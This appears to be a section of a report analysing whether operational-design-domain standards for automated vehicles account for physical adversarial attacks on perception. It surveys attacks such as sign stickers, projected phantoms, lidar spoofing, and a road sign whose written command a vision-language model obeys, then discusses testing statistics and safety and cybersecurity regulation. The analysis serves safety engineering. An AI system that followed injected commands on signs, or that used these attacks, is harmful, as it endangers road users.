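An operational design domain (ODD) can keep a car away from an attack only if the attack changes something that the description records.

PAS 1883, which Khastgir wrote for the British standards body BSI, lists operating-domain attributes (*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, 2020). The list informed the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, *Road Vehicles*, 2023). PAS 1883 is now a guide to applying the ISO standard, according to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025). Both lists have the same three main classes and give every attribute equal importance.

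| Class | Main divisions | Entries closest to the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, drivable area, junctions, permanent and temporary structures | Lane markings, type of sign, road damage and contamination |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, illumination, connectivity | Brightness, artificial light, radio interference |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic and the automated vehicle itself | Type of road user, emergency vehicles, the car's own speed |

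Khastgir classifies a sign by whether it regulates, warns or informs, whether its message can change, and whether it is permanent or temporary. ISO adds the language of any text and lets the description's writer define sign quality, but gives no scale for it. Lane markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent. Road damage means cracks, potholes, ruts or swells, and contamination includes leaves, oil and mud.

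Khastgir classifies illumination above 2,000 lux as day, below 1 lux as night, and anything in between, from a dim street to a dark afternoon, as low ambient light. Artificial light has its own entry, with street lamps and oncoming headlights as examples.

The list already allows for some differences between sensors and people. Khastgir notes that "visibility" in fog or dust depends on human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. The list also includes mirages, which are natural illusions, because reflections from a hot road can affect sensors. It does not mention artificial illusions like projected pedestrians.

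### Each attack and its nearest attribute

The table compares the attacks from the earlier sections with these lists. The last column refers to the true state of the road, as a careful observer would record it.

| Attack | Property it changes | Nearest attribute | Does the recorded value change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a sign | Local texture | Type of sign, or sign quality if defined | Type no, quality perhaps |
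| Dirty road patch | Arrangement of stains | Surface contamination | Perhaps, but ordinary dirt has the same value |
| Stickers at a junction | Marks that the network joins into a lane | Lane marking | Probably not |
| Repeating stripes | Stripe period in the image | Road structures or type of vehicle | No |
| Sign with a command | Legible text | Type and language of sign | Perhaps, if it counts as a temporary sign |
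| Projected pedestrian | Apparent object without depth | Artificial light | Sometimes, on an unlit road |
| Stop sign flashed in an advertisement | Duration | Signs with changing messages | No |
| Infrared spot on a sign | Spectrum | Illuminance | No |
| Flickering LEDs | Flicker | Artificial light | Perhaps, but not the frequency |
| Lamp pulsed between exposures | Timing of the light | Artificial light | Perhaps, but not the timing |
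| Retroreflective patches | Direction of the reflected light | Type of sign | No |
| Lidar spoofing | Pulse timing | None for light | No |
| Dented cone | Shape | Roadworks or edge of the drivable area | No |

Even when an attack changes a value in the operating-domain description, that value may not distinguish the attack from a harmless scene. An inspector might record Sato and colleagues' dirty road patch as contamination, but would record spilled mud the same way.

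A change in brightness can greatly affect an attack without changing the PAS 1883 lighting class. The patterns that Lovisotto and colleagues projected onto a stop sign worked far better at 120 lux than at 600 lux, yet PAS 1883 classes both levels as low ambient light. The "daytime" infrared test on traffic signs, at 982 lux, falls in the same class, so a system restricted to PAS 1883's definition of day would not have been driving in either test. Readers could judge the risk better from the actual illuminance than from the class.

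Neither list has an entry for a sign that appears for half a second. The "temporary" signs in these lists are those at roadworks. The standards could express duration, since ISO gives the example of a system that tolerates heavy rain for up to two minutes.

The operating-domain entry closest to lidar attacks is radio interference, which Khastgir mentions as a possible detail of the communication and positioning signals. A manufacturer could extend that entry to cover light pulses.

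An attack can also falsify the attributes that the car measures. ISO expects the system to compare current conditions with its ODD while it drives, but the car may do this with the same sensors that are under attack. A phantom car in the lidar data raises the measured traffic density. The random points from a removal attack might look like heavy snow, so the car could wrongly detect that it had left its ODD and stop. Stopping is safer than driving on, but it is also what some attackers want.

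### Same conditions, different outcome

An annex to PAS 1883 illustrates a finished operating-domain description. In Khastgir's example, the system may drive on motorways, A-roads and B-roads with at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 m wide, where traffic keeps left. The surface may be asphalt or concrete but not cobblestones, and the system handles regulatory, warning and information signs. Putting stickers on a speed-limit sign beside such a road would not change any entry in this description.

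This leads to a short argument:

1. Two scenes have the same value for every recorded attribute.
2. Perception succeeds in one scene and fails in the other.
3. If the attributes determined whether perception succeeds, it would succeed in both scenes or fail in both.

The recorded attributes therefore do not determine whether perception succeeds.

The argument is valid, so its force depends on whether such pairs of scenes exist. The cleanest pair is from simulation, where Apollo stopped before an ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit a cone with small computed dents in all 100. The simulator held everything else constant, which no road test can do. There is also some evidence from a production car. In tests on a single car park roof, one of the four commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tried displayed the ordinary stop sign on every drive and missed it on every drive with either of two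 printed patterns.

No practical list of road conditions could determine every outcome, because random camera noise can make a detector find a pedestrian in one frame and miss the same person in the next. The attacks show a more serious problem, since a person can deliberately create a difference outside the list that consistently reverses the outcome.

A projection at night makes the first premise harder to defend, because it adds light. Suppose street lamps give 10 lux and a projected pedestrian adds 50 lux to part of the road. That part, now at 60 lux, is still in low ambient light, and the entry for artificial light does not change because the lamps were already on. On an unlit road with 0.5 lux, the same projection moves that part of the road out of the "night" class and adds artificial light. The scenes with and without the projection then differ in a recorded attribute, so the argument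 fails for this pair.

A better comparison uses two projections that add about the same amount of light but show different pictures. Nassi and colleagues came close to this when they tested the Mobileye 630, which accepted projected speed-limit signs in the right shape and rejected all seven wrong shapes. The pictures may have differed slightly in brightness, but hardly enough to explain the result. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian could be checked the same way by driving it towards a projected blank rectangle.

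So the argument survives, even though limiting a system to bright daylight would keep it away from most projections.

### What an average failure rate conceals

Let a stand for the recorded attribute values and z for a factor that the description leaves out, such as a pattern on a sign. The failure rate under the recorded conditions is

P(fail | a) = Σ_z P(fail | a, z) · P(z | a)

P(z | a) is how often each value of the hidden factor occurs under those conditions, and P(fail | a, z) is how often perception fails when that value occurs. A company that tests its cars on randomly chosen scenes estimates the total, but it does not learn the separate terms unless it knows what z is and looks for it.

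Suppose a certain pattern occurs in 1 of 100,000 scenes and makes perception fail 90% of the time. In all other scenes, perception fails once in a million. The average failure rate is then

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.000001 × 0.99999 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. An attacker who puts the pattern in front of the car raises the failure rate in that scene to 90%, which is 90,000 times the average, while every recorded attribute stays the same.

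Random testing takes a long time to reveal the pattern. The chance of meeting it at least once in n independent scenes is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

and this reaches 95% at about 300,000 scenes. On average, those scenes would contain the pattern three times. The engineers would probably see two or three failures from it and would then have to work out what the scenes had in common. Dividing the tests evenly among rain, darkness and types of road would not speed this up, unless the pattern happens to be more common in one of those conditions.

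These numbers fit a stop sign on a billboard, which can occur by chance. A computed sticker design would almost never occur by chance, so its P(z | a) is close to zero until somebody prints it. Random driving would therefore almost never reveal the weakness, no matter how many miles the company drove.

If the company identified the pattern and kept its cars away from it, the failure rate in the example would fall from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

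### Why networks respond to patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation for the computed patterns. A feature, in their sense, is any number f(x) that one can calculate from an image x. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the feature is useful when

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ within some small limit:

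E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Many features that predict the label in ordinary photographs are not robust. They may be fine textures that people do not notice, but training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label. An attacker can then change those textures without changing what a person sees.

The team's best-known experiment supports this. They gave each training photograph a small computed change that made a network misclassify it, for example by labelling a dog as a cat. They then relabelled the photographs to match the changes, so that the labels looked wrong to a person, and trained a new network on them from scratch. The new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It could not have learned this from visible dogs labelled "cat", so the computed changes must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

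The explanation also accounts for transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn some of the same fragile features, so a pattern that fools one may fool the other.

The experiment used small digital changes to ordinary photographs, so it supports the account less directly for large, visible stickers on road signs. The account also doesn't fit every attack on a camera. A projected stop sign has the shape and colours that people use to recognise one, and the network doesn't check whether the sign is real. A vision-language model that follows a command written on a sign has read the sign correctly. Repeating stripes can mislead conventional stereo software that wasn't trained on data.

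It does not apply to lidar timing at all, because a false pulse gives a false distance before any network receives the points. In the Autoware test, the software found obstacles by grouping nearby points, and the vehicle still stopped for a nonexistent wall. It may partly apply to attacks on camera electronics. A flickering lamp produces coloured stripes because the camera reads out the image row by row, but the network's misclassification of the striped stop sign as a "priority road" sign may well depend on fragile features. Better training could therefore help with part of that attack but would not change the readout.

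### Adding attributes to the list

Engineers could respond by adding attributes to the operating-domain description. ISO allows this where the existing attributes don't represent the environment adequately, as long as engineers justify the addition and provide an objective way to measure it. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes such extensions for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

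This would work for some of the attacks. Instruments can measure infrared light and flicker, so a manufacturer could set limits for both. Highway authorities could grade signs by how much of the surface is damaged or covered, and the grades would also be useful for ordinary maintenance.

Computed patterns are harder to describe because their danger also depends on the car. Among the commercial cars, one model failed to detect a printed stop sign that another model detected. An attribute that captured this would have to describe the car's network as well as the road. "Contains a pattern that fools this car" would be accurate, but it only restates the failure, and nobody could measure it at the roadside without running the car's software.

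The car also has to recognise the new condition while driving. ISO requires attributes that let the system tell whether it is still within its ODD. A detector built for infrared laser spots on signs caught 96% of attacks but also flagged 6.7% of clean images. If one sign in 100,000 were under attack, the detector would raise about 7,000 false alarms for every attack it caught. A car that treated each alarm as the end of its ODD and pulled over would be useless. Slowing down slightly or checking a map would be a more sensible response to such an uncertain signal.

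Under the ISO standard, when a developer defines the operational design domain (ODD) by a zone, everything inside the zone belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. If a robotaxi company draws a boundary around part of a city and writes no exception for defaced signs, those signs fall within its cars' ODD. The company can't easily argue afterwards that the car met a condition outside its design.

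### How often the hidden condition occurs

Another objection is that researchers search for the worst case, and a high success rate in an experiment does not measure how often that case occurs. This is correct and matters for ordinary safety. If a pattern occurs in one scene in a billion and always causes a failure, it raises a base failure rate of one in a million by only 0.1%, so a manufacturer would prevent more crashes by improving its cars' perception in fog.

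The objection is weaker for a deliberate attack because the attacker decides when the pattern appears. The average may still barely change. In the earlier example, if attackers supply the pattern in one extra scene per million, failures rise from 10 to 10.9 per million. But the average gives every failure the same weight, while an attacker can choose a junction where a missed sign is especially dangerous or wait for one particular car.

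Some hidden conditions are also fairly common. Emergency vehicles flash their lights at night, and fences have repeating bars. An experiment can measure P(fail | a, z) for such a condition, and a company with many recordings can count how often z occurs. Multiplying the two shows whether the weakness deserves attention, and doing so requires no guess about attackers. Companies could do this now for flashing lights and fences, and the result would be more useful to them than another success rate from a test track.

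### Which standards and rules cover an attack

The most convincing of the three objections is that an ODD was never meant to list attacks. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that can occur where a car drives, so it distinguishes the ODD, which specifies the system, from the target operational domain, the real conditions the system will face. Where those conditions go beyond the ODD, the developer has to provide other safety measures. Leaving attacks out of an ODD is therefore a problem mainly if no other process deals with them.

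Safety and security engineers divide that work between separate documents. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor has reached its limits or a person misuses the system in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, such as a stop sign in an ordinary advertisement. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

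ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electronics. Under it, engineers work out how an attacker could cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how feasible the attack is. One method in the standard rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity the attacker needs. That method would rate putting tape on a speed-limit sign as easy and spoofing a lidar as much harder.

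UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a vehicle in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system and assess a list of threats. The list's original examples of spoofing were false messages, such as those from other vehicles or positioning satellites. A 2023 proposal aimed to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing threats, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A false laser pulse fits the idea of spoofing well, but a sticker on a public sign fits less well because the attacker never touches the car or sends it a message.

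The US regulator NHTSA is more explicit in its voluntary guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). It asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, and jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar.

| Document | Main task | Stop sign in an ordinary advertisement | Computed sticker on a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 | Describe operating conditions | No specific attribute | No specific attribute, except perhaps sign quality |
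| ISO 21448 | Find hazards that arise without a fault | Covered | Excluded as a threat, though ordinary graffiti is covered |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Manage cybersecurity risk | Not a threat | Engineers can assess it as a threat |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approve vehicles and manufacturers for cybersecurity | Not a threat | Unclear |
| NHTSA's 2022 guidance | Recommend cybersecurity practices | Not a threat | Covered by altered road signs |

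Safety engineers handle accidental failures and security engineers handle deliberate ones, but a false stop sign causes the same perception error whether an advertiser or a hacker put it there. If safety engineers set the case aside as an attack, and security engineers set it aside because nobody broke into the car's electronics, neither group will test it. A manufacturer can avoid this by giving both groups a shared list of perception failures, with separate estimates of how likely each is to happen by accident and to be caused on purpose.

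### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN vehicle forum adopted the same rules for automated driving under two agreements on 24 June 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favor. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, some of whose members also belong to the first.

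The version under the 1958 agreement, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is still open to objections, and an official told the news agency AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement begins its own process of adopting all or part of the rules, and can give notice that it is unable to. As of October 2026, neither vote by itself obliges a robotaxi company in the United States to do anything.

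The rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with requiring every vehicle to reach a single performance figure. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the vehicle must, among other things, obey traffic laws, avoid collisions with objects that matter for safety, and have cybersecurity protection and a way to update its software. Regulators audit whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

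The word "foreseeable" probably matters most for the attacks on perception. Researchers have published attacks using altered stop signs since 2017, so a manufacturer could hardly call them unforeseeable. It is less clear whether an auditor would ask for tests with computed patterns or accept tests with ordinary graffiti. The duties to obey traffic laws and avoid collisions are also broader than any list of ODD attributes, so a car that runs a stickered stop sign has broken the law whatever its ODD description includes about the sign.

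The rules may become more detailed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes draft guidance from May that explains them with examples but adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN group on cybersecurity put the automated-driving regulation's cyber requirements on its April 2026 agenda, and that at least two rounds of amendments are planned. Naming false sensor signals and altered signs among the conditions a safety case must address would remove much of the doubt about who is responsible for them.

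The rules also require vehicles to store safety-relevant data, which might help investigators after a phantom or laser attack that left no evidence at the roadside. That depends on whether the data include camera images and lidar points or only the objects the software detected. A record of detected objects alone would not distinguish a phantom pedestrian from a real one.

These rules do not cover driver assistance. The Teslas that followed false lanes and stopped for phantoms were using assistance systems, and the Mobileye unit that displayed projected speed limits was also an assistance or warning system. For cars like these, the manufacturer's duty to consider such attacks still rests on general safety law, UN Regulation 155 where it applies, and voluntary guidance.
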